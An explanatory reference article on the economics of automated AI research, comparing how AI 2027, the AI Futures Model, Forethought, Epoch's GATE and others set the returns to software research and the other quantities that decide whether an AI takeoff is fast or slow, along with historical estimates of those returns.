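# Returns to automated AI research: the numbers that separate fast from slow AI takeoff forecasts

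## The research feedback loop and the quantities that govern it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work that improves AI systems: thinking up changes to how a model learns, writing the code, running trials and reading the results. As AI systems take over more of that work, an improvement in AI can shorten the search for the next one. Forecasters disagree sharply about how this affects "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Those who forecast a fast takeoff expect it to take months or a few years, while those who forecast a slow one expect progress to speed up for a while and then settle, or never to speed up much. The disagreement depends largely on the size of a few quantities, most of which come from the economics of innovation.

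### What goes into AI progress

Developers can make a better model in two broad ways. The first is to use more training compute, the processing a model goes through while it learns, usually along with more data. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, points out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2. The second is to improve the software, meaning the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the methods for finding or making good data, and the "scaffolding", which is the code around a finished model that lets it use tools or work through a problem in stages.

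Software progress usually means a reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that matches GPT-2's original score at predicting text, a 700-fold rise in software efficiency by this measure. More data counts as a separate input, while better ways of filtering or generating data count as software. Some researchers think that most of what is called algorithmic progress is actually progress in data.

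Software research has traditionally relied on people. It now also uses AI workers, which run on inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models. Research also needs experiment compute, the chips used for trial training runs and tests, because researchers can't tell whether a new training method works without testing it. These trials use a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90% went to training that never fed directly into a public product.

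Suppose a laboratory finds a way to get the same work out of its AI systems with half the computation. It can then run twice as many AI workers on the same chips, or train a more capable model and put that to work. The larger or more capable workforce tests more changes to the software, and those that succeed raise efficiency again. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next halving of computation takes more work than the last.

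### The law of motion

Economists write this contest between a growing workforce and scarcer ideas as a single equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to several kinds of software. In the notation used here it reads:

Ȧ = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software efficiency, and Ȧ is how much A rises per unit of time. R is research input at a given moment, with people, AI workers and experiments combined into one number. The constant δ sets the units and the overall pace.

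The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling research input doubles the pace of progress. Below 1, people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, for example, doubling research input raises the pace by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A constant research effort yields constant percentage growth forever if β = 0, but if β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth from the same effort.

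The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to software research. When λ = 1, the equation implies that A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research input, so each doubling of that input produces 1/β = r doublings of A. For any λ, if research input grows at a constant rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast.

As long as people do the research, a positive β means that a staff of fixed size makes slower and slower percentage progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that fields from agriculture to semiconductors fit this pattern, and that they have kept growing only by adding researchers. Full automation changes the source of R. If AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, then research input is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency with which AI workers run on them, so R = cA. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

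Ȧ/A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Only the last term changes over time. As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if the two are equal, which gives exponential growth, and falls if λ is smaller. Since λ > β is the same condition as r > 1, progress on fixed chips accelerates only when r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the same result and adds that, above the threshold, A reaches infinity at a finite date. No real technology does that, so the equation must stop holding before then.

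Forethought illustrates the feedback loop with a toy example. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half, and later ones are shorter still. The threshold between slowing and accelerating progress is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

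The threshold of 1 depends on R = cA, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency yields exactly 1% more research input. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. They multiply r by the response of research effort to AI capability and by the response of capability to software efficiency, and the product has to exceed 1. If a 1% gain in efficiency added only 0.5% to research input, r would have to be above 2. If better software made each AI worker a better researcher as well as a cheaper one, an r somewhat below 1 might be enough.

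### Ten doublings at different values of r

A worked example shows how strongly the pace of software progress depends on r. Suppose λ = 1, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The times below are this reference's own calculations from the law of motion, not a published forecast.

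| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 43 months | 160 months |

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about a year and a half at r = 1.2 and more than thirteen years at r = 0.7. The first two doublings differ much less, taking 5.7 months at r = 1.2 and 7.0 months at r = 0.7, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy measurements of a real laboratory. λ affects how abruptly progress speeds up or slows down, and a lower λ makes the change more gradual. At λ = 0.5, ten doublings take about 15 months if r = 2 and 64 months if r = 0.7.

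Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Forethought assumes an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, reasoning that a huge automated workforce would start at a much faster pace than people manage today. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, therefore distinguish the size of the initial jump when AI takes over from whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards.

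The arithmetic also leaves out limits on how far software can improve. If some low-level code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit, in which AI improves one component of training but not another. If the two components start out using equal amounts of compute, even a perfect solution to one only halves the total, so progress is fast at first and then stalls. Estimates of the limits for software as a whole are mostly guesswork. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts them 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first systems that can fully automate AI research, and ten doublings cover about three. Wherever the limit is, r has to fall as software approaches it, so Davidson and colleagues treat any period of acceleration as one part of an S-curve.

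The four-day doubling in the table would require a laboratory to put an improvement to use within four days, but the main training phase of a leading model can last for months. Forethought responds that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, it could make a run three times shorter and still give the model ten times more effective training. That seems possible, although it would leave less of the gain for raising capability.

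### Substitution between inputs, and research taste

Research input consists of both labour and experiments, and treating it as one number hides the difference between them. In an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, every gain in efficiency increases the supply of AI labour but not the hardware available for experiments. The pace of research then depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments.

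Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. Here the inputs are research labour and experiment compute. If σ is near 0, the two are useful only in nearly fixed proportions, so extra AI workers add almost nothing without more compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. If σ is 1, more labour always increases output, but by a smaller percentage than labour grew. If σ is below 1, what extra labour can add has a ceiling, which depends on σ and on how much labour matters initially.

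Suppose the elasticity of substitution σ between research labour and experiment compute is 1, and each has half the weight in research input R. Doubling AI labour while holding experiment compute fixed then raises R by only 41%, so r, measured as the return to all inputs together, must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Epoch AI likewise argues that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if progress needs experiments as well as thought. Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a later algorithm lets a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop can run experiments at that scale. This reply works if small experiments are a good guide to what happens in large models. But if the informative experiments are always near the size of the largest model the laboratory can train, a fixed stock of chips still limits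 how many it can run.

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue and at interpreting their results. It matters most when experiments are scarce. A team that gets a usable finding from one trial in ten learns twice as much per chip as a team that gets one from every twenty, even if both write code at the same speed. Forethought lists ways abundant AI labour might improve experiments, including catching bugs before a run starts, putting the most promising ideas first and stopping a run as soon as its result is clear. Picking promising ideas takes taste, while catching bugs mostly takes diligence, and an AI system could be much better at one than the other. Cunningham and colleagues give a lack of taste as a reason AI might help with some parts of research but leave human labour as the bottleneck for the rest.

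### From faster tasks to faster progress

Most measurements of AI's usefulness cover something much narrower than the pace of AI progress. A task speedup is the factor by which AI shortens the time a single task takes. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, including coding and all other work. The overall R&D speedup is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress, after accounting for compute and other inputs. Each factor is usually smaller than the one before it.

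In a made-up example, a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and an AI tool makes the coding five times faster. A week's work now takes 68% of a week, so a task speedup of 5 gives an uplift of about 1.5. Even instant coding would raise the uplift to only about 1.7, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. If everyone in the laboratory gets the same uplift of 1.5, λ = 1, and labour and experiment compute again carry equal weight with a σ of 1, software progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.2. If half of each year's improvement in AI comes from software and half from growth in training compute, which the tool does not affect, AI progress as a whole runs about 11% faster. Cunningham and colleagues make the same general point that research output rises by less than the uplift on human tasks, because labour is only part of what research needs.

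This shrinkage is usual but not inevitable. Researchers who can code faster will tend to code more, and may attempt projects that weren't worthwhile before, so the fixed 40% in the example is a little too pessimistic. Better research taste could also make each experiment yield more, raising the overall speedup above what faster coding alone would suggest. Another bias makes estimates too optimistic, because people give AI the tasks it does best, and a speedup measured on those tasks is weak evidence about the tasks they keep.

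### Good's argument and the missing premise

People often conflate three claims about the loop. The weakest is that AI helps research, which is true whenever researcher uplift is above 1. A stronger claim is that AI can fully automate research. Cunningham and colleagues take this to mean that AI can make technological improvements on its own at least equal to those of human researchers, and at the same cost. A laboratory might still employ people because of regulation or habit. The third claim is that AI progress sustains its own acceleration, so that it keeps getting faster even while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. When software alone drives this acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, it is called a software-only intelligence explosion.

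Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" for all of them. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper point out, in a note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, that some writers apply the term to any feedback, others only to fully autonomous development, and at least one to growth faster than exponential. The two researchers gave up using it as a technical term.

An early argument that automation would lead to an intelligence explosion appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a British mathematician, imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He also called the machine the last invention that people would ever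 need to make. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the full passage.

The word "unquestionably" is too strong for Good's premises. They establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Cunningham and colleagues object that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent the explosion, and the r = 0.7 case in the table shows how. In that case, AI does all of the research from the first day and every generation of software is better than the one before, as Good supposed, yet each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. For full automation to lead to an explosion on fixed chips, r must also be above 1, or above whatever threshold applies once experiments are properly weighted, and whether it is has to be measured.

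## What fast and slow forecasts assume about automated research

Several groups have made forecasts by choosing values for these quantities. In the fastest of the detailed forecasts, AI takes about a year to go from matching the best human programmers to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Sceptics expect automated research to make software less than ten times more efficient before progress starts to slow. Few of the values were measured directly. Some forecasts omit a quantity, so comparing them sometimes requires inferring the missing value from the rest of the argument.

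### AI 2027: human research time divided by AI speed

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The final part of the scenario is based on *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which divides that part into steps between four milestones. A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any person at AI research, and a superintelligence is far better than any person at every cognitive task.

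For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help or growth in compute. They then divide that time by a "progress multiplier", the factor by which AI speeds up software progress. The multiplier rises gradually between milestones.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Forecast time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 4 months |
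| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

These are medians with very wide ranges. For the last step, the 80% interval for human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the first step takes no time.

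The forecast is fast because the multiplier keeps rising. If it stayed at 25 after the second milestone, the last two steps would take about four and a half years instead of under six months. The rise depends on how much better than people AI can become at research, and the evidence for that is a survey of eight friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with a factor of about 3.25 coming from research taste. The step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher is defined as twice the gap between the median and best researcher, so the multiplier grows by a factor of 3.25 squared, or roughly ten.

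The multiplier of 25 has a similar basis. Multiplying together the speedups from all the ways a superhuman researcher could save time gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and relied on two survey-based methods, which gave 26 and 24. The first starts with researchers who work 30 times faster but have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of work. Based on informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a tenfold cut in compute would leave research at 40% of its current speed. Extending this to a thirtyfold cut reduces the speedup from 30 to about 7. Adding more copies and raising them all to the level of the best researcher brings it to 26, after a deduction for the blind spots that copies of one AI share.

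The forecast implies returns to software research, r, of about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that ten years of research at the 2025 pace would produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and that five more years would produce one equal to its best. This means a 50% increase in cumulative effort makes the AI about five times more productive. Nobody has built either system, so choosing five years over ten for the second stretch is a guess. If it took ten, r would be 2.3, and the time humans alone would need for the next step would rise from 19 years to 60. With the same AI speedup multipliers, that step would then take 11 months instead of four.

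Kokotajlo and Lifland defend a high r by arguing that most estimates miss part of the gain from better software. Researchers can fairly easily measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old result. Working out how much compute the old algorithm would need to match the new result is much harder, and in some cases no amount would be enough. They compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. The argument is a reason to expect a higher r than efficiency data suggest, but it doesn't quantify the difference.

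### How the AI Futures Model turns taste into progress

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, replaced these separate estimates with one simulation. It starts with current AI and simulates the automation of coding, then of research taste, and then any acceleration that follows. It calculates software progress as follows.

The model first adds up the coding labour of people and AI agents. It combines this with experiment compute to get experiment throughput, X, a measure of how much experimental work the laboratory gets done. The elasticity of substitution σ between coding labour and experiment compute is about 0.87, so on a fixed stock of chips coding labour can raise throughput only up to a ceiling. The model then multiplies throughput by research taste, T. The product is research effort, which enters the same law of motion as before, with A again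 standing for software efficiency:

Ȧ = T · X · A^(1−β)

Taste completes a feedback loop, because better software lets the same chips train a more capable AI, and a more capable AI has better taste. The forecasting model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and the top researcher, roughly one in a thousand, a taste of 3.7. It assumes that AI moves up this scale, and beyond the top human level, at a steady rate as software and training compute grow. AI taste counts only where it beats a human's, so the laboratory's average taste rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers and much faster once AI passes the best.

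In the median case, each doubling of software efficiency raises taste by 0.248 of a doubling, and β is 0.315. Taste therefore doubles when software becomes about 16 times more efficient. By then new ideas are about 2.4 times harder to find, so research slows down even though taste has doubled. Each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of AI Futures Project's simulations, improvements in taste were instead enough to make each doubling shorter, which it calls a "taste-only singularity".

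The December model gives slower takeoffs than AI 2027 largely because of this calculation. AI Futures Project calculated that r in the older model was 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, which means each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Only 17% of the new simulations sped up that quickly. Most of the difference comes from how quickly AI's taste improves, which the group now estimates from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

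The table below varies only the growth of taste, using the model's formula with chips and coding labour fixed and no limit on software. Six doublings make research 64 times faster, a little less than the 80-fold rise in AI 2027, from 25 to 2,000.

| Growth of taste, compared with the median in December 2025 | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for six doublings, if the first takes one month |
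|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.21 | 10.1 months |
| 16% faster | 1.07 | 7.1 months |
| 27% faster | 1.00 | 6.0 months |
| 50% faster | 0.90 | 4.7 months |
| Twice as fast | 0.78 | 3.5 months |

Raising one setting by about a quarter is enough to turn slowing progress into accelerating progress, and the forecasters disagree by more than that. AI Futures Project listed each forecaster's estimates in its delayed second-quarter update for 2026. Eli Lifland raised his setting for the growth of AI taste from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4, which together make taste grow about 16% faster. Compared with Lifland's old settings, taste grows roughly 50% faster with Daniel Kokotajlo's (3 and 4) and 45% faster with Brendan Halstead's (2.69 and 4.35). If the same proportions apply to the December median, Lifland's new settings still imply a gradual slowdown, while the other two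 forecasters' settings imply acceleration.

The full simulation also includes growing compute, which speeds up takeoff even when taste alone would not. With Lifland's December settings, it gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The 2026 update made takeoffs somewhat slower by simulating the training runs a laboratory needs before it can use better software. Halstead gave a 25% chance that sequential steps missing from the model would prevent a takeoff in under six months.

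### Forethought's simulation, one setting at a time

Forethought's August 2025 simulation uses far fewer settings and doesn't model taste separately. It begins when a laboratory can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. Forethought assumes σ = 1 between research labour and experiment compute, with equal weight on each, and a λ of 0.6 for work done in parallel. Having 30 times as many researchers therefore raises the pace of software progress by a factor of 2.8, and making them think 30 times faster raises it by 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have found many of the easier improvements by then.

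The median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Here r is the return to research labour alone, with experiment compute held constant. Forethought started with an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition, then adjusted it in several steps up to 4 and back down to 1.2. As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily to zero. With the median settings, r drops below 1 after software has improved by almost two orders of magnitude, so progress accelerates at first and then slows.

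Forethought ran the simulation many times with different settings. In 57% of the runs, the first year after full automation brought at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace, and in 18% it brought at least ten. Software supplied only about half of recent progress, so three years of AI progress corresponds to six years of software progress. AI 2027 falls towards the fast end, since Forethought roughly estimates about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

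With every setting at its median, Forethought's equations give about 4.4 years of AI progress in the first year. The next table shows the result of moving one setting at a time to the bottom or top of its range. These figures are calculated from the published equations, and Forethought did not report them. Eight software doublings count as a year of AI progress, because Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and accounted for half of progress.

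| Setting | Range | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 to 10.9 |
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| Effect of doubling parallel labour on the pace, in doublings | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.2 to 4.5 |

The outcome depends most on r. When r is 0.4, the initial speedup fades so fast that the first year brings no more progress than an ordinary recent year. When r is 3.6, software comes close to its assumed limit in about three months. The size of the initial speedup has the next largest effect. When r is 1.2, an initial speedup of 2 gives much less progress in the first year than a speedup of 8. Someone who expects experiments to slow down an automated laboratory can therefore forecast a slow first year without disputing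 Forethought's r.

The distance to the limits matters less over one year, but it determines how long any acceleration can last. To get its range, Forethought estimated how much less efficiently AI learns than a person, then added guesses about how far human learning is from the best possible.

### What the slower forecasts assume

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy. Its equation for software progress looks much like the one in other forecasts, but the research input is money:

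Ȧ/A = θ · I^λ · A^(−φ)

Here, I is annual spending on software research, and θ and φ correspond to δ and β in the law of motion. AI first has to raise economic output, and some of that output has to go into research. The model therefore leaves out the short loop that drives the faster forecasts, in which better software directly adds to the research workforce.

The values also mean that extra spending speeds up software progress only slightly. GATE sets the exponent on research labour at 0.4 and φ at 0.32, which gives an r of 1.25. But it assumes that a 1% increase in spending buys only about 0.35% more labour, so the exponent on spending is 0.14 and the returns to research spending are about 0.44, far below 1. Spending ten times as much makes software progress only 38% faster.

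GATE also sets a much lower limit on software efficiency. Its table of defaults puts the limit at 10,000 times the 2025 level, although the accompanying text gives 100,000, and growth slows steadily as software approaches it. With the 10,000 limit and constant research spending, efficiency grows 70% a year at the start, but about 8% a year once software is 100 times more efficient. Returning growth to 70% at that point would take several million times as much spending. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a limit of 10,000 far too low and note that an earlier model of Davidson's used a trillion.

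GATE is not a direct forecast of a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that its developers don't claim it makes good predictions for the period around or after full automation. Ryan Greenblatt, reviewing the model for Epoch AI, noted that it doesn't distinguish compute for experiments from compute for training and inference, so it can't show how a shortage of experiments would affect research. GATE also doesn't imply that advanced AI is far away, since its median settings produce artificial general intelligence in 2034, according to AI Futures Project.

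Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expect most of AI's value to come from broad use across the economy, argue more directly against a software-only intelligence explosion. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise their case, r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiment compute and data. If r starts above 1, it soon falls below 1, and the explosion ends before software becomes ten times more efficient. Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI research needs such a wide range of skills that AI might automate much other work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies have strong reasons to automate AI research early, plenty of data to do it with, and good results so far with coding.

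Erdil and Barnett's position is closer to Forethought's median than it first appears. In Forethought's simulation, if r starts at 1.1 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, r falls to 1 after a tenfold gain. Lowering r from 1.2 to 1.1 is therefore enough to produce the brief acceleration that Erdil and Barnett describe. Software would keep improving after that point, and would do so quickly if the initial speedup were 8. A forecast of slow takeoff must therefore also assume a small initial speedup or a rapid fall in r. Erdil and Barnett's argument about experiments could support either assumption, but the summary gives no number for them.

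METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, forecasts large gains in research output even with low returns to research labour, about 0.3 at the middle of his ranges. Kwa deliberately left out superhuman taste and assumed that AI never automates quite all research tasks, and that the remaining tasks always limit overall progress. In the median simulation, AI still automates 99% of AI research in 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Much of this increase comes from growing compute, so the model provides little evidence about a software-only explosion.

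### The assumptions side by side

The values of r in the next table don't all measure the same thing. Kokotajlo and Lifland count increases in the value of AI's research work, Forethought converts software gains into an equivalent number of parallel workers, and GATE counts savings in compute. The figure for the AI Futures Model is the ratio of taste growth to β, the closest equivalent to r in that model. "OOM" means order of magnitude, a factor of ten.

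| Assumption | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Forethought | *GATE* | Erdil and Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | About 4 | About 0.8 from taste alone | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.25 for labour, 0.44 for money | Near or below 1 |
| Experiment compute | A tenfold cut leaves 40% of research speed | σ with coding labour about 0.87 | σ with research labour of 1, equal weights | Not separate | Important enough to hold r down; no number |
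| Growth of research taste | Tenfold gain beyond the best human at the third milestone | 19% per doubling of software efficiency | Not separate | Not included | No number |
| Initial speedup of software progress at full automation | 25 | Calculated within the model | 8 (2 to 32) | None directly | No number |
| Distance to software limits | No fixed limit | Limit on taste | 6 to 16 OOM after full automation | 4 OOM from 2025 | No number |
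| Resulting pace | Superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year | Automated coding to superintelligence: 26% within one year, 43% within three | 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one | No forecast for after full automation | Less than a tenfold software gain from the explosion |

Forethought's median r is almost the same as GATE's r for labour, but their results diverge because only Forethought lets better software supply more researchers. The two fast forecasts from the same group differ more in r than Forethought and GATE do. Comparing r values alone would therefore miss much of the disagreement between forecasts.

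### Many settings, little data

The main objection to these models is that they turn many guesses into results that look precise. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and 8 in Kwa's version. Kwa warns that complex models are more prone to overfitting and harder to understand. One parameter controls whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing it could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He thinks nobody can define time horizons precisely enough to determine that parameter's value.

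The record of AI 2027 lends the objection some support. When AI Futures Project rebuilt its models, it found that the old timelines model had assumed software progress never got harder, so a constant twofold boost from AI would double the growth rate forever. It also found a bug in how the model filled in AI's speedup between the present and the first superhuman coder. Changes to how the new model treats AI's help before that milestone, including fixes for both problems, pushed the milestone's forecast date back by about two years. Errors like these are hard to spot from the output because the forecast can still look reasonable.

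The modellers accept much of this. Forethought warns that its inputs are very uncertain and that readers should take at most one significant figure of its results seriously. AI Futures Project says that many of its values are intuitive guesses, but argues that a model at least lets others see and change them. That is an advantage over an unexplained judgement, though it does not make the guesses more accurate.

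Kwa's own simplification gives the modellers some support. He concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. In his version, only β and how quickly better AI takes over more tasks had a large effect on when AI automates research. But the test covers the period before full automation and leaves out superhuman taste, which has the most influence on takeoff in the larger model.

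In its 2026 update, AI Futures Project also responded to the problem with time horizons by adding two other ways to predict automated coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and the group became somewhat more confident. The methods are not fully independent, since the same people chose the settings for each. The group says its members tried to choose settings before seeing the results, but that Lifland had seen a simpler version's output before choosing some of his, and that existing views may have unconsciously influenced them all.

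Takeoff forecasts rest on even less evidence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He expected little evidence on takeoff in the following year, and thought that how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than the value of any parameter. Some evidence arrived in 2026. Early results from P-Zero Research's forthcoming evaluation of AI research taste led Lifland to raise his taste settings and influenced Halstead's.

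## Historical estimates of the returns to software research

Most forecasters who choose a value for r start from the historical record of software research. People did nearly all of that research, so forecasters can use it to estimate how quickly software improvements get harder to find before AI takes over the work. Central estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 4. Much of the spread comes from different choices about what to count as software progress and as research.

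### Dividing one growth rate by another

Under the law of motion, when research input grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. Dividing efficiency's growth rate by research input's growth rate over the same years therefore gives an estimate of r, provided that both were growing steadily.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates r for computer algorithms of all kinds. On problems with large datasets, the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year. To estimate research input, Forethought used the number of programming jobs in the United States, which rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and the number of computer science degrees, which rose 20- to 25-fold. These increases equal roughly 7% a year, and 28 divided by 7 gives an r of 4. Each doubling of cumulative research would then have made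 algorithms 16 times more efficient. However, few American programmers do research on algorithms, and close to half of the algorithm families barely improved, which the median doesn't show. Forethought puts little trust in this estimate of r.

The shortcut can also fail when the data are good. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test changes on a shared platform. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests run per day by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full law of motion to about 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024 gave an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

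The two estimates differ because progress in chess was not steady. At the average growth rates, the fitted exponents (0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β) imply that the pace of progress was falling by about 16% a year. Dividing the averages assumes a steady pace, so it overstates r here. It would understate r in a field where progress was speeding up.

Chess is the best-measured case, but the 95% interval for r is roughly 0.53 to 1.12, so r could be above or below 1. The estimate also measures research input by the number of tests rather than the number of people. It therefore describes the returns to running more experiments, which an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips could not easily do.

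### Estimates for different kinds of software

Few other fields have a detailed record of efficiency over time. For four fields without one, Erdil and colleagues combined a single average rate of improvement with a count of the authors publishing in the field. They used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it using the data. The range for r started at 0.03 to 37, and a single growth rate narrowed it considerably. But one data point isn't enough to test whether the law of motion describes the field correctly.

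In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same approach to language models and computer vision, using counts of papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their results alongside other published estimates. The intervals below cover 90% of the probability (95% for chess), except Forethought's ranges, which are judgements.

| Domain | Source | Central r | Interval or range | Research input |
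|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Tests per day |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Authors |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Authors |
| Logic-problem solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Authors |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Authors |
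| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Papers |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Papers |
| AI software overall | Forethought, March 2025 | None given | 1 to 4 | Several measures |
| AI software, hardware held constant | Forethought, March 2025 | None given | 0.5 to 2 | Judgement |
| AI software | Forethought's August 2025 simulation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Adjusted from computer vision |

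A field can have a high r even if it progressed slowly. Logic-problem solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, took two years to double in efficiency. Their r is high because the number of authors grew by only about 9% a year. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months, but the number of authors also nearly doubled each year.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the intervals include 1. The language-model estimate matters most for AI research, and its whole interval is above 1. That result relies on the number of language-processing papers being a good measure of the research behind language models. Many of the ideas came from outside language processing, and a paper count doesn't measure how much compute the work used.

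Forethought reached its range of 1 to 4 by adjusting estimates like these, using judgement rather than measurement. Measures of training efficiency leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and ways to make a model run faster, and Forethought judged that these might raise r by up to a factor of two. It thought that new capabilities, which efficiency measures only partly capture, might plausibly add another factor of two. It then lowered the range, also by judgement, to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory whose hardware stays fixed.

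### How fast software has improved

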